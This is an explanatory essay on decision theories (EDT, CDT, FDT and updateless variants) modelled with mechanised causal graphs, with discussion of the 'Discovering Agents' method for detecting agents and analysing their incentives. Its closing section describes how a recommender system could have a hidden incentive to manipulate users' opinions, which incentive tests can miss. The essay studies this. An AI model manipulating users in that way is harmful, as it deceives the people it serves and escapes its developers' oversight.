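| FDT | E[U ∣ do(D̃)], logical-causal model | one-box | one-box | cooperate |

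By convention, the plain names EDT and CDT refer to updateful theories, while plain FDT is updateless. The three problems do not distinguish all six theories, because on these problems EDT gives the same answers as updateful FDT, and updateless EDT gives the same answers as FDT.

Updateless CDT was already in the literature under names such as "policy-CDT". An agent using it could learn the model it needs from an experiment that randomly assigns decision rules, rather than actions, to similar agents. The agent defects against its twin because, in the physical graph, changing its own rule does not change the twin's.

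The same limitation leaves updateless CDT open to what Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail. A researcher can release a virus that will cost a wealthy AI system $150 million unless it pays $100 million, and he releases it only if he is confident that the system will pay. If changing the system's decision rule would change his prediction, a system using updateless CDT refuses to pay, and he leaves it alone. But suppose he bases his prediction on the system's original source code, which he obtained before the system could modify itself. The code is then a common cause of the system's rule and his prediction, so intervening on the rule does not change the prediction, and the system pays.

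### Updateless EDT as a substitute for FDT

Updateless EDT needs only statistical associations between decision rules and outcomes, so it avoids the unsolved problem of learning a logical-causal model. MacDermott and colleagues think it is "probably an adequate substitute for FDT", both for making decisions and for analysing the incentives of machine-learning systems. As far as they can see, the two theories disagree only on problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion.

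In that problem, a lesion causes a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion develop the cancer, and smoking does not cause it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. If smoking were a perfect sign of the lesion, an EDT agent would expect $990,000 from refraining and $11,000 from smoking, the same figures as in Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent smokes, because smoking adds $1,000 whether or not the agent has the lesion.

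Let L be the lesion and C the cancer. If the lesion affects the agent's decision rule, the graph is:

L → D̃ → D → U and L → C → U

Conditioning on D̃ leaves the path D̃ ← L → C → U open, so an updateless EDT agent doesn't smoke. Applying do(D̃ = d̃) cuts the arrow from L to D̃, so an FDT agent smokes. Updatelessness makes no difference because the agent has no observation to ignore.

Yudkowsky and Soares also consider the problem "badly confused", but they use it against EDT. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking would not be correlated with the lesion. The EDT agent must therefore live among people who decide differently, and not know that they do.

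The standard defence of EDT here is the "tickle" defence. As Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains it, sophisticated agents can break such correlations by introspecting their own beliefs and desires. The mechanised graph shows how this would help updateless EDT. Suppose the lesion produces an urge K that the agent notices. The urge is then an observation, and the rule specifies what to do on feeling it:

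D̃ → D ← K ← L → C → U

The arrows from D̃ and K meet at D, which blocks the path, so an agent's rule is no longer evidence about its lesion. Updateless EDT therefore smokes, as FDT does. The two theories disagree again only if the lesion influences the rule itself without the agent noticing.

MIRI's Scott Garrabrant makes a similar point in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*. He says evidential and causal theories are hard to separate once both are updateless, because an ideal Bayesian reasoner has the tickle defence, but he adds that no real agent is an ideal reasoner. A machine-learning system may well not be able to observe how training shaped its decision rule, so hidden common causes are a practical concern in one of the uses MacDermott and colleagues have in mind. Demski mentions another possible exception, Troll Bridge, in which a troll destroys a bridge if the agent crosses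 it because of faulty reasoning. He says EDT fails there, while variants of FDT often succeed.

Conditioning may even have an advantage when copies are imperfect. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues that two agents running similar but not identical algorithms will reliably cooperate if they use logical conditional probabilities, but not if they use the causal form of FDT. The case for conditioning as a substitute is therefore good where correlations come from predictors and copies, and weaker where something the agent cannot detect affects both its rule and its payoff.

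### Updateful FDT and XOR Blackmail

In the table, updateful FDT one-boxes in Newcomb's problem. Its formula does not give this result on the graph as drawn, because do(D = d) cuts the link from D̃ to D and leaves the prediction alone, as in CDT. MacDermott and colleagues suggest reversing that link, on the intuition that choosing an action should logically affect the decision rule:

D → D̃ → P̃ → P → U and D → U

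An intervention on D now changes the prediction, and the agent one-boxes.

But the reversed graph does not fit the paper's definition of a mechanised network, in which D̃ must be a parent of D and determine its distribution. It also conflicts with Kenton and colleagues' account, in which intervening on an object-level variable leaves its mechanism unchanged. In Transparent Newcomb, the arrow from P to D completes the cycle D → D̃ → P̃ → P → D, and the paper avoids cycles of this kind by making predictions depend on the rule. A single action also does not determine a whole rule, since taking one box when it is full leaves open what the agent would do if it were empty.

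We can still calculate the table's answer for Transparent Newcomb, because do(D = d) removes the arrow from P to D and so breaks the loop. Conditioning on a full box then favours two-boxing by $1,000. However, the model before the intervention is not a causal Bayesian network.

MacDermott and colleagues say that updateful FDT and EDT "intuitively disagree" on XOR Blackmail, a problem that Soares and Fallenstein introduced as "evidential blackmail". An AI system that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who predicts the system perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. He sends a message asking for $100 million if either there is a scandal or the system would pay on receiving the message, but not both. The message explains all this.

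Once the message has arrived, paying is conclusive evidence that there is no scandal, and refusing is conclusive evidence that there is one. An EDT agent prefers losing $100 million to losing $150 million, so it pays. But paying does not prevent a scandal. An agent whose rule is to pay loses 0.004 × $150 million + 0.996 × $100 million = $100.2 million on average, while one whose rule is to refuse loses only $0.6 million. CDT and all three updateless theories refuse.

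The reversed graph does not give updateful FDT a different answer from EDT. With S for the scandal and M for the message, the relevant part of it is:

D → D̃ → P̃ → P → M ← S

The operation do(D = pay) makes the researcher predict payment. Conditioning on the message then rules out a scandal. The agent therefore compares the same two losses as an EDT agent does, and it pays.

The agent would refuse to pay if it first updated on the message and then asked what would have happened had it chosen differently. Paying would gain nothing, because the decision does not affect the scandal. But the same procedure changes the verdict on Transparent Newcomb to one-boxing. With a perfect predictor, an agent that sees a full box would conclude that the box would have been empty had it two-boxed. Neither order of these two steps gives both two-boxing in Transparent Newcomb and refusal in XOR Blackmail.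 Updateful FDT therefore needs a more exact definition than a formula and a reversed arrow provide.

MacDermott and colleagues also believed that no updateful version of FDT had appeared in the literature, though they noted a resemblance to work by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. In the 2021 exchange, which they cite, Demski had said that updateful FDT "is basically TDT", or timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2010.

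### Garrabrant's three axes

An earlier classification also comes from this exchange, in which Garrabrant describes a cube with three axes. A theory can be evidential or causal, can be updateful or updateless, and can treat the agent as a physical object or as an algorithm. A physical agent chooses for itself, here and now, while an algorithm chooses for every agent like it in situations like this.

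MacDermott and colleagues doubt that the cube's eight corners represent eight different theories. To an evidential agent, evidence about its own choice is also evidence about the choices of similar agents, and vice versa, so it should not matter whether the agent thinks of itself as a body or an algorithm. They therefore merge the physical–algorithmic axis into the evidential–causal one, as a distinction between physical and logical causality. *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform* likewise observes that someone who favours cooperating with an exact copy could accept EDT and still regard the agent as a physical object.

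Demski would rather split the physical–algorithmic axis than remove it. He distinguishes agents that choose an action for one instance, an action for all their instances, or a policy. Combined with the other two axes, this gives twelve positions. It also separates choosing a policy from not updating, which MacDermott and colleagues combine on a single axis. Demski uses counterfactual mugging to distinguish an updateful agent that evaluates policies from an updateless one. In this problem, a predictor asks you for money after you lose a coin toss. Had you won, it would have paid you much more, but only if it predicted that you would pay after losing.

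MacDermott and colleagues note a difficulty for the merger in a footnote. The updateless decision theory that Wei Dai proposed in 2009 is supposed to be evidential, updateless and algorithmic, yet it seems to disagree with updateless EDT about the smoking lesion. If so, thinking of oneself as an algorithm matters to some evidential agents. MacDermott and colleagues respond by treating Dai's notion of dependence as logical-causal. Dai may not agree. Soares recalls in the exchange that Dai hoped to derive dependence from conditioning under logical uncertainty and did not endorse FDT's use of causal graphs.

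## "Discovering Agents" and the meaning of arrows between mechanisms

MacDermott and colleagues took the idea of linking mechanisms from work on how to tell whether a system is an agent. In "Discovering Agents" (2022), Kenton and colleagues, including MacDermott and Everitt, proposed that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

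Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on where one draws its boundary. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat will behave as before. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat most reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error, the same way. The training process is an agent, but the finished policy usually isn't, because it no longer adapts.

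### A mouse on ice

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D), but the floor is icy. Its position X follows its choice with probability 0.75, and otherwise it slides the opposite way. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1. The mouse's utility U is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it does not, so the object-level graph is D → X → U. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are:

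Going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, the two figures swap. A mouse that knows about the move will go left. It will also go left if the cheese stays put but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time. If both things happen, going right is best again.

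The mechanism X̃ is the chance of slipping, and Ũ is the placement of the cheese. The mouse's decision rule, D̃, responds to both, which gives the arrows X̃ → D̃ and Ũ → D̃. These arrows make sense if the mouse plays many rounds and learns from earlier ones, even though they seem to run backwards in time, from what happens after the choice to the rule behind it. An intervention on a mechanism then changes every round, so the mouse can adapt to it. An intervention on an object-level variable changes a single round after the mouse has finished learning, so the mouse behaves as usual.

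Dawid drew "parameter variables" for ordinary variables in 2002 and acknowledged that they might be linked, but did not study the links. Hammond and colleagues added the links in their mechanised games. In one of their examples, a worker and a firm's hiring system may each choose a decision rule based on how common hard-working people are, so arrows run from that parameter to both rules. Kenton and colleagues also credit Hammond's group with distinguishing interventions made before agents choose their policies, which the agents can adapt to, from interventions made afterwards.

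### Finding agents by experiment

An experimenter tests for an arrow from one variable to another by fixing all the other variables, varying the first and watching the second. If the second ever responds, there is an arrow. The experimenter has to try many settings of the fixed variables, because the second may respond under some settings and not others. For example, if the mouse slides the wrong way exactly half the time, it has an even chance of getting the cheese whatever it does, so moving the cheese gives it no reason to change its rule.

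An arrow into D̃ does not yet reveal what the mouse wants, since the mouse responds to the ice as well as to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues therefore pick out "terminal" arrows. An arrow from W̃ to Ṽ is terminal if it passes two tests:

- Ṽ still responds to W̃ when W no longer affects anything else. This shows that W matters for its own sake.
- Ṽ stops responding to W̃ when V no longer affects anything else. This shows that V was adapting because of its consequences.

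The arrow from Ũ to D̃ passes both tests. It passes the first because U has no effects to remove. It passes the second because the mouse would have no reason to adapt to the position of the cheese if an experimenter carried the mouse to a square regardless of its choice. The arrow from X̃ to D̃ fails the first test, because the mouse would stop caring about the ice if its position made no difference to whether it got the cheese. A variable is a decision if its mechanism receives a terminal arrow, and a utility if its mechanism sends one out. So D is a decision, U is a utility and X is only a means. These labels depend on which variables the modeller includes, since X would count as the utility if U were left out.

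Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct graph of decisions and utilities under five assumptions. The proof assumes that agents maximise expected utility after any change to the mechanisms, each taking the other agents' rules as given, and that they break ties in a fixed order. It also assumes that only the mechanisms of decisions receive terminal arrows, and that experimenters can make any variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way. Finally, each agent's decisions must lead to its own utilities, and no chain of such links may join two agents. A robot and a human who share one utility violate this last assumption, and the procedure merges them into a single agent.

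### Arrows into the rule and arrows out of it

In the mouse's graph, the arrows that identify an agent lead into D̃, whereas the arrows that distinguish the decision theories lead from D̃ to the predictor's mechanism in Newcomb's problem and to the twin's policy in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma.

In Newcomb's problem, the player's decision rule D̃ should have incoming arrows too. An EDT player would take both boxes if the opaque one could hold at most $500, and a CDT player would take one box if opening the transparent one carried a fine. Their rules therefore depend on Ũ, which MacDermott and colleagues leave out of their diagrams. The omission does no harm, because the player knows the payoffs and do(D̃ = d̃) cuts all the arrows into D̃. Those arrows show how an agent came to have its rule, and the effects of having it appear in the arrows out of D̃.

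Hammond and colleagues' definition is too narrow for some predictors. It allows an arrow between two mechanisms only if the arrow ends at a decision rule. The arrow D̃ → P̃ is therefore legitimate if the predictor is an agent, such as a person who earns a bonus for accuracy and would change the forecast if the player's rule changed. If the predictor is a brain scanner wired to the box, the arrow requires the looser definition in *Discovering Agents*, which lets any mechanism influence any other.

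*Discovering Agents* also contains an example in which an arrow out of a decision rule matters. Two agents, here called Alice and Bob, make the choices A and B. Alice's choice affects only Bob's payoff, while Bob's choice affects both payoffs:

A → Uᴮ ← B → Uᴬ

No route along the arrows leads from A to Alice's own payoff, Uᴬ, which is why Kenton and colleagues call it a "non-descendant utility". But there is a route from her decision rule:

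Ã → B̃ → B → Uᴬ

Suppose, with invented payoffs, that Bob earns $1 for going the same way as Alice, whose choice he cannot see, and Alice earns $10 whenever Bob goes right. If Bob has learned Alice's rule, she earns $10 if her rule is to go right and nothing if it is to go left. But if Alice takes Bob's rule as given, she is indifferent between left and right, because her choice in this round won't change his.

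The assumptions in *Discovering Agents* exclude an Alice who exploits this route, and the procedure wrongly labels her choice and her payoff as chance variables. Kenton and colleagues ask which agents would learn to influence their utility through their decision rule, and how to extend the procedure to cover them. The current experiment would probably miss such agents because it fixes Bob's rule while varying Alice's payoffs, which blocks the route she would use.

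The route has the same shape as D̃ → P̃ → P → U in Newcomb's problem, with a predictor in Bob's place. Kenton and colleagues do not draw this comparison, which is an inference from the two graphs, but it suggests an answer to their question. An EDT agent in Alice's position would go right, because going right is evidence that Bob has learned to do the same. An agent that follows any of the three updateless theories, including updateless CDT, would also go right, but a CDT agent would have no reason to.

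The parallel is incomplete because Newcomb's player can also gain $1,000 directly through D → U, so the procedure would recognise the player as an agent. However, an agent that takes the predictor's mechanism as given will take both boxes, whatever that mechanism is. The agents covered by Kenton and colleagues' proof would therefore act like CDT agents in Newcomb's problem.

### When changing the rule changes the prediction

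All of this depends on whether the arrow from D̃ to P̃ is really there. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), Arvid Sjölander of the Karolinska Institute, who compares his variable for an agent's decision theory to D̃, derives the threshold at which a policymaker should prefer EDT to CDT. Let x be the small prize and z the large one. For a given theory, let a be the probability that an agent takes both boxes, and y the probability that the predictor expects this. The average winnings are

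x × a + z × (1 − y).

Everyone takes both boxes under CDT, so a = 1, and everyone takes one under EDT, so a = 0. If y is higher by Δ under CDT than under EDT, people earn x − zΔ more under CDT. CDT therefore does better only if Δ is less than x/z, which is 0.001 with the usual prizes.

EDT agents apply the same threshold to a statistical association, whereas Δ is the effect of an intervention. They take one box if the probability of having been predicted to two-box is higher among two-boxers than among one-boxers by more than x/z. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the difference is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If the predictor relied only on age, sex and education, this difference could be large and Δ would still be zero. EDT agents would then take one box and each lose $1,000.

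Sjölander also proves, more generally, that CDT does at least as well as EDT if the agents' models are correct and the choice of theory affects their winnings only through their actions. This result need not hold in Newcomb's problem, because the choice of theory may also affect the winnings through the prediction.

The form of the dependence matters as well as its size. Suppose a predictor can detect each player's odds of two-boxing and always predicts the more likely choice. A player who randomly takes both boxes 49% of the time will always find the million and earn $1,000,490 on average, more than EDT or CDT would earn. Sjölander notes that a theory that randomises can sometimes beat both.

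Sjölander's complaint that MacDermott and colleagues do not separate subjective from objective expectations applies to the arrow from D̃ to P̃. A player might believe that a machine has scanned their brain when it has only read their CV. The player's graph then contains the arrow, and a rule of one-boxing has an expected payoff of $990,000. In reality, changing the rule would not affect what is in the box, and a player who one-boxes forgoes $1,000. MacDermott and colleagues describe their graphs as one agent's view of the world, but they also use them to calculate what agents would actually win, which is justified only if the agent's view is correct. Sjölander's comparison also assumes correct models, but he states the assumption and gives the agent's model a separate variable.

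Neal reaches his verdicts by asking how a predictor could work in practice. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where a predictor is right 80% of the time. The predictor might use church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. Any of these could correlate with how people think about the boxes, but none would change if a player reconsidered, so Neal takes both boxes.

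He supports this with an "impersonal" version of the problem, in which the predictor makes a single forecast for everybody. It fills the opaque box for all players if most people are one-boxers, and for none otherwise. Suppose the players know only that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, and think these equally likely. A player who considers themselves typical and takes one box should then be 80% confident that most people do the same. EDT values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000. But the opaque box is either full for everyone or empty for everyone. Two-boxers therefore always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, so the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument for one-boxing fails here.

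Neal adds that if you knew which common causes linked your choice to the forecast, you would take both boxes, whatever those causes were. He concludes that you should take both even if you don't know the causes. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, rejects this kind of argument, replying that an agent without this information faces a different problem, because its choice is still a symptom of what is in the box.

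These cases are also relevant to MacDermott and colleagues' suggestion that updateless EDT can stand in for FDT. If upbringing or education shapes both the player's rule and the forecast, the graph contains the path D̃ ← C → P̃, where C is the common cause. Updateless EDT conditions on D̃ and takes one box, while updateless CDT intervenes on D̃ and takes both. FDT also takes both, unless its logical graph connects the player's reasoning with that of the people whose choices informed the forecast. A predictor that works from statistics could therefore separate updateless EDT from FDT, as the smoking lesion does, and Neal argues that people could build one with present-day methods.

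Neal also defends the smoking lesion against Ahmed, who had called it absurd to suppose that the lesion works by making people adopt a particular decision rule. Neal describes a population in which everyone wants to smoke and knows that smoking does not cause cancer. If smokers still have more cancer, then since everyone's desires and beliefs are the same, the lesion must be acting on how people decide.

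Neal's exception for predictors that simulate the player does not make him a functional decision theorist. As Cooper and colleagues point out, a player who may be simulated can influence either the physical choice or the prediction, but never both, whereas an FDT agent regards itself as influencing both. Neal notes, however, that the gains of $499,500 each to the real and the simulated player add up to $999,000, the same difference an FDT agent finds between the two rules when the predictor is perfect.

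Whether there is an arrow from D̃ to P̃ can also depend on when the intervention happens. In Cooper and colleagues' example of a prediction based on DNA at birth, intervening on D̃ in adulthood leaves P̃ unchanged, so the graph should show DNA as a common cause of the two. If "changing the rule" meant editing the genome before the predictor read it, the prediction would change. The same story can thus support either graph until the modeller specifies what an intervention on D̃ involves and when it happens.

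### Incentives under different decision theories

MacDermott and colleagues hope that mechanised graphs will let researchers analyse the incentives of agents that follow different decision theories. Earlier work, including some by Everitt, had done this for CDT agents in machine-learning settings. According to one test in that work, an agent may have an incentive to control a variable if it lies on a directed path from the agent's decision to its utility. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction is not on any such path from D, so a CDT player has no incentive to influence it. But the prediction is on a path from D̃ to the utility, and under a natural extension of the test, an updateless player would have that incentive.

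Kenton and colleagues had already found a problem with tests of this kind. Everitt and others had proposed a recommender system that chooses content to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. Because the user's later opinions are not on the path to its utility, the system seemed to have no incentive to manipulate them. But if the developers built the model from past users' clicks, the way people react to recommendations affects the model's predictions and therefore the system's policy. The ordinary graph does not show this dependence. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such analyses are reliable only if no arrows run into the mechanisms of non-decision variables.

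The graph of Newcomb's problem violates that condition, because an arrow runs from D̃ into the mechanism of the prediction. A modeller could restore the condition by treating the predictor as a second agent, but the existing test is for single agents. Kenton and colleagues met this limit in a learning system where an "actor" chooses actions using a "critic's" estimates of their rewards. If only the critic counts as an agent, the graph wrongly implies that the system has no incentive to influence its surroundings. If both count, the single-agent test does not apply, and they write that someone would first have to develop a concept of incentives for several agents.
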